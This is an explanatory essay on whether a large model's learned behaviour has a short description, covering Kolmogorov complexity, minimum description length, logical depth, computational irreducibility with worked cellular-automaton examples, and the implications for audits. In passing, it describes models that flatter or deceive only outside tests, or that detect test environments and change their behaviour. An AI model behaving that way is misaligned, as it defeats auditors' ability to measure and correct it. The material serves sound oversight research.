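# Can a Large Model's Learned Behaviour Be Described More Briefly Than the Model Itself, and What Does That Mean for Auditing?

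## What is a compressed description of a model, and what does an audit need from it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Developers write the procedure that sets these numbers but don't choose the numbers themselves, so when the model flatters its users, or refuses some requests and grants others, there is no design document to consult. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such programs, try to write one afterwards. A compressed description of a model is an account of its behaviour that is much shorter than the model's numbers but still predicts, to a stated accuracy, what the model does. Whether a large model has such a description is a question for both mathematics and experiment. The answer matters to auditors, who try to find out what a model tends to do before millions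 of people rely on it.

### Weights, activations and tokens

The numbers are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, called neurons, with each weight setting the strength of one connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Most current models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer, whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the word being processed.

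Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with the input. Each layer combines the previous layer's activations according to its weights and passes the result on. In an image network, the early layers typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later ones to faces.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One pass through the layers uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes, and the same question can get different answers. After the main training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on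 people's ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights again and produces much of the manner that users notice.

### Mechanism, behaviour and approximation

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its response to any input, and can read or alter every activation along the way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" because its practitioners know everything about the network at the level of matrix multiplications but still cannot say why it does what it does.

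A compressed description of a model can be behavioural or mechanistic. For a model that tends to agree with users who are wrong, a behavioural description might be that when the user states an opinion before asking, the model endorses it four times in five. This makes no claim about the inside of the model. A mechanistic description gives the internal steps, for example that certain components detect that the user has stated an opinion, and their output raises the probability of agreeing words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach a different standard of faithfulness to each. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match, so the activations predicted by the explanation at each layer must be close to the real ones. They define explanatory faithfulness over a stated distribution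 of input data, and an explanation that fits on one distribution may fail on another.

The full list of weights is an exact description of a model, and so is the list of every multiplication it performs. Any description a person could read will be approximate, and an approximate description has a definite meaning only once someone specifies the set of inputs, the measure of error, and the largest error ε they will tolerate. If M(x) is the model's output on input x, E(x) is the output the description predicts, and d measures the difference between them, then "E describes M" becomes the testable claim that the average of d(E(x), M(x)), over inputs from a named source, is at most ε. A stricter version requires d(E(x), M(x)) ≤ ε for every x in the set.

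The choice of inputs, error measure and tolerance all affect whether a description counts as accurate. The description "this model refuses to help with weapons" might hold almost without exception on requests from ordinary users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The error measure could compare the probabilities of every next token, which is very demanding, or only check whether each answer amounts to a refusal. A tolerance that sounds strict may still allow many errors. If a model lies in one conversation out of 10,000, the description "honest" is 99.99% accurate on average, but over a million conversations a day it is wrong a hundred times.

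### Counting bits

Mathematicians measure the shortest exact description of a string of symbols by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. The first million decimal digits of π take up about 3.3 million bits, but a ten-line program of a few hundred characters, or perhaps 3,000 bits, can compute them from a series expansion. A million rolls of a ten-sided die look much the same, but with overwhelming probability no program for them is appreciably shorter than the digits themselves. The choice of programming language hardly matters for long strings. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the shortest programs for a string in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the string is.

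No program can take an arbitrary string and return the shortest program that prints it. Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, but we can rarely know whether a shorter one exists. Lower bounds are also hard to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a constant L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string has complexity above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts L at no more than a few thousand on typical machines, while frontier models contain terabytes of information. So nobody should expect a proof that a particular model's weights have no short description in Kolmogorov's sense, and theorems about how long an accurate explanation must be need a different basis.

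Kolmogorov complexity also leaves no room for a description that is nearly right. The minimum description length principle does. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, and Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put its core in a sentence: the best explanation of a set of data is the shortest description of that data. In its simplest form it prefers the hypothesis H that minimises

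L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number it takes to state the data D to someone who already has the hypothesis. Grünwald illustrates it with curve fitting. A straight line through scattered points is cheap to state and leaves large errors to list. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors and saves nothing. For his points a cubic does best, with a few coefficients and small leftovers.

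The same calculation applies to a model's behaviour. If a log records whether a model refused or granted each of a million requests, listing the outcomes one by one takes a million bits. If a one-sentence rule correctly predicts all but 1,000 of them, specifying those exceptions takes about 11,400 bits, so the rule and exceptions together are far shorter than the log. Nearly all of this shorter description is the list of exceptions, which may be the part an auditor most needs to read.

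### Three things that "short" can mean

So far "short" has meant few bits. People also call a description short if getting an answer from it takes little computing time, or if a person can remember and use it. For trained networks, a description can be short in one of these senses and far from short in another.

The clearest example is the training recipe, which consists of the code, the data and the random seed. Anyone who runs it on hardware that does the arithmetic in the same order gets exactly the same weights, so the recipe is an exact description of the model. For AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, the recipe is also very short. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero used no human data, only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, yet training produced a large network with superhuman play. A language model's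 recipe is much longer because it includes the training text. If a model has, say, 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the weights fill about 140 gigabytes. The uncompressed text fills some 60 terabytes, at roughly four bytes a token, so the recipe is shorter than the weights only for someone who already has the text.

Using the recipe is also very slow. Finzi and colleagues adopt the usual estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token, and running the finished model takes about two per weight for each token it processes. On the figures above, producing one 1,000-token answer by retraining the model from the recipe takes about 45 billion times as much computation as running the finished model.

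Charles Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* defines an object's logical depth as the plausible number of computational steps in its causal history, a measure of the computation needed to get from a concise description to the thing it describes. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. A random string is shallow because the shortest way to produce it is more or less to print it, which is fast. A long row of zeros is also shallow because a tiny program produces it quickly. The second million digits of π are a better candidate for depth. They look random, and no small, fast program for them is known. The known small program has to compute π, discard the first million digits and print the next million. Bennett adds that their depth remains unproven.

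His formal definition, as he restated it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), has two parameters. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in time less than d is itself compressible by at least s bits. In other words, any faster account of the object carries at least s bits of padding. AlphaZero's weights seem to fit. The program that simply prints them is fast and enormous, and the small program that yields them has to go through the whole of training. For a language model, Bennett's relative version is the better match: y is deep relative to x if all near-minimal programs for computing y from x run slowly. A model's weights are plausibly deep relative to its training text, although that is a conjecture, and a shortcut may exist. (Computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome nobody can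 find with substantially less work than running it, is a related idea about processes.)

This is why the recipe explains so little. Bennett treats an object's minimal program as its most plausible history, and the recipe does explain the weights in the sense that it describes how they were produced. But someone who wants to know why the model agrees with mistaken users cannot get the answer from the recipe without running the training. The recipe may contain hints, such as ratings that rewarded agreement, but these are hypotheses that need to be tested on the finished model.

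One repair is to limit running time. Finzi and colleagues minimise the same two-part sum as before, but only over programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. If that limit is lower than the number of steps training takes, the training recipe no longer qualifies, and the description must again include the weights or something like them. How much structure there is to find then depends on the observer's computing budget. This effect can be so large that someone who has only the object cannot find a short description that exists. For example, a cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string, so the string has a short description. Yet on standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody with a realistic computing budget and no seed can tell the string from coin tosses.

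Neither bits nor running time measures whether a person can use a description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. The same is true of a network shrunk to a quarter of its size by rounding its weights. They distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they warn that these measures may rank explanations differently. Counting entities comes closest to what a reader cares about, but it is easy to game, because an explanation with three parts scores well even if each part is a table of a million numbers.

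### What an audit asks

An audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has a specified kind of disposition, and it ends in a finding with a stated level of confidence. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving, in a class of situations. Auditors of value-laden behaviour study what a model favours or avoids, rather than what it knows or can do. They may have black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, or white-box access, which also covers weights and activations.

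1. Existence: is there a class of situations in which the model shows the disposition?
2. Frequency: how often does the disposition show on a known set of inputs?
3. Absence: is the model free of it on every input it could receive?
4. Cause: what produces it?

An auditor can show that a disposition exists by finding examples of it. One strange answer is weak evidence of a stable tendency, so the auditor repeats the question, varies the wording and checks whether the behaviour persists. This does not require a description of the whole model, and a partial description helps mainly by suggesting where to look. Whether a disposition is absent is a separate question, which a failed search cannot settle.

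An auditor can estimate how often a model flatters by sampling. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the known set produce no flattery, the rate on that set is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size. A good behavioural description could reduce the sampling needed. Neither method provides assurance about inputs from outside the set, and a model that flatters only outside tests would pass with a measured rate of zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and adds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

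Showing that a model lacks a behaviour is far harder than showing that it has one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, so an auditor cannot test them all. A description with a small average error is not enough, because it may still miss the behaviour entirely. The auditor needs a description with a guaranteed bound on its error for every input, or a proof that works directly from the weights. A language model typically gives nearly every token some tiny probability, so almost any sentence is possible in principle. A sensible claim of absence is therefore that the probability of the behaviour stays below a stated threshold on every input.

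An auditor trying to establish the cause of a behaviour needs a description that is faithful to the model's internal steps, at least in the relevant part of the model. Two models could produce identical outputs on the logged conversations, agreeing with the same mistaken users, for different reasons. One lacks the relevant fact and agrees with whatever the user writes. In the other, the activations encode the right answer, but later layers override it. More training on facts might fix the first model but would do little for the second.

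## What is computational irreducibility, and does it apply to trained networks?

A description of a model saves an auditor work only if it gives an answer sooner than running the model would. Some systems may not allow this. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram described processes as computationally irreducible if nobody can find their state after a million steps without carrying out every step or doing an equal amount of work. His standard examples are cellular automata, which are simple enough to run by hand. He now argues that trained neural networks owe their abilities to computationally irreducible processes, and that nobody should expect a general account of how the networks work.

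### Two rules worked by hand

The simplest cellular automata consist of an endless row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step each cell takes a new colour, which depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2^8 = 256 such "elementary" rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. For rule 30 the outcomes are 00011110, which is 30 in binary:

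| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each cell takes its left neighbour's colour, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Suppose the row starts with a single black cell. The pattern around it is 010, so it stays black. The white cell on its left has the pattern 001 and the one on its right has 100, so both turn black, and the row becomes 111. At the next step the middle cell has the pattern 111, so it turns white, and the row becomes 11001.

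Rule 90 is even simpler. A cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From the same starting cell, the two rules give these rows:

| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 10100000101 |

The rows of rule 90 are the rows of Pascal's triangle, with black for odd numbers, white for even numbers and a white cell in each gap. The cell p places to the right of the centre in row n is black exactly when k = (n + p)/2 is a whole number from 0 to n and the binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd. By a theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878, C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. In row 5 (binary 101), the cell three places to the right has k = 4 (100) and is black, while the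 cell one place to the right has k = 3 (011) and is white. Finding a cell in row 1,000,000 this way requires comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, while working through all the rows would take about a trillion cell updates.

Nobody has found a comparable formula for rule 30. Its rows look random, apart from some regularity near the left edge, and the only known way to find row 1,000,000 is to compute nearly everything above it.

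### A definition, and what mathematicians have proved

Wolfram informally stated computational irreducibility as the claim that the only way to know step n is to go through all the steps before it. This is too strict. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, imagine one algorithm that passes through states slightly different from an automaton's, and another that quickly corrects the final state. Together they reach the right answer without going through the automaton's states. Taken literally, the informal statement would make the automaton reducible, even though the two algorithms save no work.

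*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives the repaired version. Let f(n) be the state after n steps. An enumerating machine for f is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that writes down f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, up to f(n). Let T(n) be the time an efficient enumerating machine needs. An approximation of this machine writes down other results r(1), r(2), …, r(n), and a fixed converter can turn each r(i) into f(i) in a time at most proportional to T(i)/i. Since T(i)/i is the average time per step, the converter can do only roughly one step's work. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it does so by running such an approximation and then converting the last result. So no machine computes an irreducible function faster than the fastest machine that goes through all the steps.

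The definition concerns how running time grows as n grows without limit. For any single finite result, as Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program just prints the answer. Constant factors don't count either, and they cite a general theorem that a Turing machine can be redesigned to do the same job in any chosen fraction of the time, apart from the time it takes to read the input. A method a hundred times faster than running the system is therefore compatible with irreducibility, and it would be very useful to an auditor. Zwirn's *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also cites work by Reisinger and colleagues in which irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents the problem.

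Proofs of irreducibility are scarce. Zwirn writes that nobody has yet shown rule 110, the most thoroughly studied of the elementary rules, to be irreducible under his definition. Mathematicians have shown that rule 110 is universal, which means that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. Because of this proof, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, count rule 110 as irreducible in a looser sense, and they knew of no other elementary rule with such a proof. Universality does limit shortcuts, because a method that greatly sped up a universal machine on all its inputs would also speed up every program it can run, and theorems about running time forbid that. But particular inputs can still have shortcuts. For example, an all-white row under rule 110 stays white forever, so it is easy to predict.

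In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved a sharper result, that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. Predicting here means finding the colour of a given cell t steps after a given starting row. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of the input's size (here, the length of the row plus t). Predicting rule 110 is in P because plain simulation solves it in such a time, and it is P-complete because every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If a very large number of processors working side by side could predict rule 110 almost instantly, they could therefore solve every problem in P almost instantly too. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P have to be solved one step after another, which would rule out such a drastic shortcut. A milder one could still exist, such as a method that takes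 t operations where simulation takes t². The theorem also concerns the hardest starting rows, which may be very different from typical ones. There is no comparable theorem for rule 30, whose irreducibility remains a conjecture.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram applied the idea of computational irreducibility to trained systems. He used what he calls a rule array, which can learn but is simple enough to draw. It works like a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step has its own rule, chosen from two. In his first example, these are rules 4 and 146. The pattern of choices corresponds to a network's weights.

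To train an array, the program mutates one randomly chosen entry, runs the automaton and keeps the change unless the result is further from the goal than before. One goal was a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Another was a pattern that lasts 30 steps in an array whose cells compute either AND or XOR of two inputs. That run made 1,705 mutations, of which 780 went into the final array. Wolfram also trained arrays to compute a numerical function, using the position of a black cell to represent the number. That training made 50,000 mutations.

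The training usually succeeded, and different random sequences of mutations led to different arrays. When Wolfram drew the results, most looked disordered even though they gave the right answer. He could follow every cell but could not identify a mechanism. His explanation is that simple programs produce a huge variety of complicated behaviour, and training searches through it until it finds something that fits the goal. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

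He concludes from this that one can trace each step of a trained system, but that in general there will be no human-level explanation of why it works. He also infers a trade-off, because guaranteeing in advance what a system will do requires making it computationally reducible, and a system that makes the fullest use of computation will be capable of irreducible behaviour. He thinks that training systems under a requirement that they be understandable would probably forfeit the successes of machine learning.

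Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that follow simple laws of their own. The molecules of a gas, for example, move in very complicated ways, but the gas as a whole flows smoothly. In machine learning, he points to the smooth curves of a large model's error during training, though he doubts that such regularities will reveal much about how the system processes information. For an audit, the question is whether a disposition such as flattery or deception lies in one of these pockets.

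### How much do the arrays show?

Wolfram expects that his trained arrays contain irreducible processes, but he doesn't prove it for any of them. His evidence is that the pictures look complicated and that he saw no mechanism in them. Rule 90 shows that such evidence can mislead, because a row from the middle of its pattern can look irregular to someone who doesn't know about Pascal's triangle.

His own experiments also show that at least part of the mess comes from the search procedure and isn't forced by the task. For the task of lasting a fixed number of steps, he notes that a person can build a simple solution by placing the second rule at one well-chosen spot. Random mutation normally misses this solution. But when he started from a uniform array and used a method that tries every possible change and takes the best one, it found a solution he calls "mechanical". The same method got stuck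 on the numerical function. Large networks train by gradient descent, which follows the direction of steepest improvement in all weights at once, so it isn't obvious which of the two searches is the better guide to them.

The trade-off between power and understanding looks weaker in one of his examples than in his summary. He took the function that rule 30 applies to three cells and used ordinary engineering to build an array for it, step by step from a formula. The result is much larger than the smallest arrays that compute the function, and larger than those that mutation finds, but it computes exactly the same function, and anyone with the formula can see how it works. In this case, the understandable array needs more space but is no less powerful. Nobody knows whether the extra space would be manageable for a language model.

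An array that keeps a pattern alive for exactly 50 steps may have no readable mechanism, but its behaviour on the input it was trained for can be described in half a sentence. Wolfram ran one of the arrays that compute the numerical function on every possible starting row, including rows with many black cells, which never occurred in training. The most common result was a blank row, followed in frequency by the two correct values of the function and then by both values at once. Small changes to the starting row switched the result, and he found no simple way to say which changes would do so. If large models are like this, a short description of their behaviour could work very well on familiar inputs but be useless on strange ones.

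Finally, the formal definition of irreducibility applies only to a quantity that can grow without limit. Any particular trained array has a fixed size and runs for a fixed number of steps, so the definition does not apply to it, or to a single pass through a trained network. We can ask whether a model is irreducible only after specifying which quantity grows.

### Park's case against detailed interpretability

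In 2022 Peter Park's post *The limited upside of interpretability* used irreducibility to argue that interpretability research has limited value for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities. Park, who comes from biology and the social sciences, draws on work by ecologists led by Beckage. They have argued that ecosystems are computationally irreducible because the relevant features of a niche are hard to state in advance, communities of species are complex, and ecosystems can create states that never existed before. Park thinks the same causes will operate when an advanced AI agent interacts with its surroundings. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the agent does in an environment is to run it in exactly that environment, and studying its internals offers no shortcut.

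Park accepts that coarse models can predict some things. An ecologist can predict roughly what mixture of tree species a forest will have, but not which species will fill a given gap in the canopy. He argues that such predictions tend to be limited in scope and usually give only the direction of an effect. His example of a rare precise prediction is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male offspring as female. He cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. It was a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons upward, and he thinks it failed because of irreducibility. He would rather rely on simple safety plans, such as restricting the actions available to the system.

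The commenters in the thread mostly accepted that nobody will predict an advanced system's behaviour in detail without running it, but they denied that this matters as much as Park thinks. One of them, Erik, argued that detailed knowledge of the internals might support a coarse prediction. A person who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though no one can foresee its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is in a test environment, and that it behaves very differently when they alter the result of that check. Erik called this unrealistically optimistic, but he saw nothing in Park's argument that rules it out.

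Another commenter, Beth, objected that the same argument would imply people can't predict each other. Human brains in human societies are at least as complicated as any ecosystem, yet people predict each other well enough from goals, habits and knowledge. Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, listed the advantages of studying networks over brains: researchers can read every activation exactly, intervene wherever they like and repeat an experiment on identical copies. One reader complained that irreducibility turns predictability, which is a matter of degree, into a yes-or-no property. Chemistry and ecology, for example, both use coarse models, with very different success. Asking only whether a network is irreducible leaves out how hard it is to predict.

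Park agreed with Beth that modelling people by their goals and habits yields useful predictions, and he conceded to Erik that a lucky researcher might extract an important coarse fact from a model's internals. But he expected such luck to be rare. He argued that an intention to deceive is probably a fine-grained trait at the level of the internals, even if it looks simple from outside. Biologists learned that evolution gave animals a sex drive, rather than a direct wish to maximise their offspring, almost entirely by watching behaviour. They still know little about which genes produce that drive. Even perfect knowledge of a model's internals leaves out the environment in which people will later use the model, so a prediction that held in every test may fail afterwards.

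That last point is the strongest in the thread, and it doesn't depend on irreducibility. Nobody can draw a guaranteed conclusion about circumstances they know nothing about. The point also counts against Park's alternative, because an auditor who doesn't know the future environment can't run the model in it either. Erik made the related point that running a deceptive model gives it the chance to do the harm. Park argues for irreducibility by analogy with ecosystems and offers no definition or measurement that would settle whether a given network has it. His claim that coarse predictions are narrow is more concrete, and cellular automata allow a direct test of it.

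### Coarse-graining automata

In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, both physicists, set out to see whether automata that look irreducible have simpler laws at a larger scale. Their method groups the cells into blocks of N and gives each block a single summary colour, according to some projection P. They then look for a new rule, B, that acts on the summary colours. Running the original rule A for N steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running B for one step:

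P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x.

The condition allows no errors. If two rows have the same summary at the start and different summaries N steps later, the attempt fails.

Their best example is rule 146, one of the two ingredients of Wolfram's first arrays, which produces seemingly random patterns. A cell turns black when it and its two neighbours form the pattern 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black, and white otherwise. If the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black, the law for the blocks can be derived in a few lines.

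Suppose three neighbouring cells are all black after some step. If the leftmost cell's pattern was 001, the next cell's pattern began with 01, and no pattern beginning with 01 gives black. If it was 100, the next cell's pattern must have been 001, so the third cell's began with 01, which also fails. The leftmost pattern was therefore 111, which forces 111 for the other two. So three black cells in a row can only come from five, five from seven and seven from nine. Conversely, nine black cells in a row leave the middle three black after three steps. A block of three cells is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black before.

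This is rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and its two neighbours were black. After t steps on the coarse scale, a block is therefore black if and only if it and the t blocks on either side of it were all black at the start. This formula predicts the coarse behaviour of a chaotic-looking system without any simulation. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, shows that replacing one non-black block with another can alter the fine pattern over an ever-growing region, though these changes never appear in the coarse pattern.

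But the summary contains very little. In a random starting row, one block in eight is black. After one coarse step the share is one in 512, and after two it is one in 32,768. So almost from the beginning, the coarse description amounts to "no solid black blocks" and omits the interesting activity. Park's complaint about scope applies well here.

It fits others less well. Rule 184 is a toy model of single-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The resulting automaton has three colours, which correspond roughly to what a traffic engineer would ask about: empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

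In rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If P marks that pattern as black and every other block of five cells as white, the coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This is an exact but useless law about a system that Israeli and Goldenfeld regard as irreducible. They also describe a better example, an artificial system in which each cell holds a letter that evolves by rule 110 and a digit that evolves by rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole system is as hard to predict as rule 110, but the digits are easy to predict. An irreducible system can therefore have a perfectly predictable part, which may be the part somebody cares about. However, we have no reason to expect a language model's dispositions to be independent of the rest of the model in this way.

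Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions are rule 30 (Wolfram's favourite example), rules 45, 106 and 154, and the mirror images and colour reversals of these four. They suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked computing power, and in the 2006 paper they argue that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the scale increases.

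Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended this search. For blocks of N cells there are 2^(2^N) possible projections onto two colours. At N = 7 that is about 3.4 × 10^38, and they estimate that trying them one by one would take around 10^27 years. Their program abandons a partial projection as soon as it breaks the condition, which let them cover every pair of elementary rules up to N = 7 on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all at block sizes of five or six, but the same 16 rules still had none. No one has a method for proving that a rule can't be coarse-grained at any scale, so whether rule 30 can be is still an open question. Checking a proposed coarse description is easy, but finding one may take an enormous search, and you can't tell where to look from the rule's appearance.

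Even rule 30 has a simple law of a different kind. Suppose a coin toss decides the colour of each cell in the starting row. Each cell's new colour is its left neighbour's colour, swapped or not depending on the other two cells. Since the left neighbour is equally likely to be black or white whatever those two are, the new cell is too. The new cells are also independent of each other, which can be shown by working along the row from right to left. The next row is therefore also a row of coin tosses, as is every later row, so on average exactly half the cells are black after any number of steps. This law doesn't predict the colour of any particular cell, and its proof needs a random start. But it gives the frequency of black cells, with a short proof, for a rule where every search for a coarse-grained law has so far failed.

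These results concern exact laws for systems with a uniform rule. Describing a language model is easier in that the description only has to meet a stated tolerance, but harder in that the model has billions of different weights, where an elementary automaton has eight outcomes. The automata results don't establish which difference matters more. They do show that irreducibility in the fine detail doesn't determine whether the coarse behaviour is irreducible too.

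### Where sequential steps enter a language model

Irreducible processes need many steps, each depending on the one before, but a single pass through a transformer has few. A model with 100 layers does 100 layers of sequential work whether the input is a greeting or a difficult proof. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, with realistic limits on arithmetic precision, a single pass can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. These circuits may grow wider for longer inputs but not deeper. If one pass could predict rule 110 for any row and any number of steps, every problem in P could be solved in very few parallel steps, which almost nobody believes.

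A single pass may be hard to describe even though its depth is bounded. Depth measures sequential time, and a shallow computation can still involve billions of multiplications with no known summary. Whether such a computation must have a long description is a question for information theory. The bound on depth does mean that a single pass is not a long evolution like that of rule 30, with a million successive states and no way to skip ahead.

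Irreducibility becomes possible again when the model generates text, because each pass builds on the tokens before it. A 1,000-token answer from a 100-layer model can involve up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in later work that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of intermediate tokens it may write grows as a power of the input's length. Such a model could write out the rows of rule 110 one after another, and predicting its final answer would then be as hard as predicting rule 110.

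A model that can run programs can start a computation of any length and act on the result. One that works with people or other models receives inputs that depend on its own earlier actions, which is the situation Park had in mind. Some questions about unlimited runs are undecidable, which is a stronger limit than irreducibility. Zwirn notes that no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life (a two-dimensional automaton), whether the pattern will eventually die out. A claim that an agent with unlimited time and memory will never do something could be undecidable in the same way, but a claim about its first 10,000 actions can in principle be checked by running them all.

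The standard transformer's design gives auditors some help. Later passes can reuse activations from earlier ones, but any chain of computation longer than the number of layers has to go through tokens the model has written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. A long irreducible process in such a model would therefore leave a record of its intermediate stages in the text. The record may be hard to interpret, because the words' role in the model's later computation may differ from their meaning to a reader. Designs that feed hidden activations back into the next step without turning them into text would not leave this record.

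### What would show that a disposition is irreducible?

Suppose someone claims that a model's tendency to deceive users late in a long task is irreducible. To make this precise, we need a quantity that grows, and the natural choice is the number n of tokens or actions in the run. Let g(x, n) be 1 if the model deceives the user at step n of a run that starts from situation x, and 0 otherwise, with the random choices of tokens fixed in advance. The tendency is irreducible if no method can find g(x, n) with substantially less work than running the model for n steps. An auditor would want a definition that allows the method to be wrong in a stated share of cases.

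It is easy to prove that a model's behaviour is hard to predict in the worst case. Suppose a model that follows instructions reliably is told to compute n steps of rule 110 from a given row, then flatter the user if the middle cell ends up black. Predicting flattery on prompts like this is as hard as predicting rule 110. But this doesn't show that the model's everyday flattery can't be described briefly. A more useful proof would have to cover the situations in which people actually use the model, and mathematicians have few tools for proving that typical cases are hard.

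Irreducibility can still be tested by experiment. Researchers could record many long runs and give several kinds of predictor a fixed share of the computation each run took, first one per cent, then ten, then fifty. The predictors might include a written rule, a smaller model and a reading of the activations at the start. It would be evidence of irreducibility if none of them did better than guessing from the overall rate until its budget came close to the computation of the full run, and if this persisted as the runs grew longer. Neither Wolfram nor Park reports a test like this for any disposition. Such a failure could never be conclusive, because the right summary may exist and be as hard to find as a projection among 10^38 candidates. But a single predictor that works on new runs, at a stated error rate and with much less computation than the full run, is enough to refute the claim for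 those situations. Even if every predictor failed on individual runs, the overall rate of deception might still be easy to estimate, just as half of rule 30's cells are black although nobody can predict which.

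## How short can an accurate description of a large model be?

Irreducibility limits how quickly anyone can predict a process, whereas other theorems limit how short an accurate description can be, even if its reader has unlimited time to compute. Since 2025, several papers have used these limits on length to argue that people can't fully explain large models, or can't verify them. Their proofs are short enough to follow in full, and most establish less than the papers conclude. Measurements of how much information trained networks hold also help show what a long description would contain.

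### A much shorter description is wrong somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model M and an explanation E as functions from inputs to outputs. Kolmogorov complexity can be defined for functions as well as strings, and K(M) is the length of the shortest program that gives M's output on every input. A network with a billion weights that always answers "yes" therefore has a very small K. According to Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, if K(E) is smaller than K(M) by more than a fixed constant, then E and M differ on at least one input.

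To prove it, suppose that E is shorter than M but agrees with it everywhere. Then E and M are the same function, so the shortest program for E also computes M. K(M) is therefore at most K(E), which contradicts the assumption that E is shorter. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of K and holds for any function, trained or not.

Rao then allows errors. For each length k, let ε(k) be the smallest error that any description of at most k bits can achieve, either on average over a named source of inputs or in the worst case. As k grows, ε(k) never rises, because a higher limit still allows every shorter description. The worst-case error first reaches zero at k = K(M), while the average error may reach zero sooner if the average leaves out some inputs. Conversely, let κ(δ) be the fewest bits that bring the error down to δ. For example, in the log of a million refusals and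 grants, with 1,000 exceptions to a one-sentence rule, a few hundred bits bring the error down to 0.1%, and removing the rest takes another 11,400 bits.

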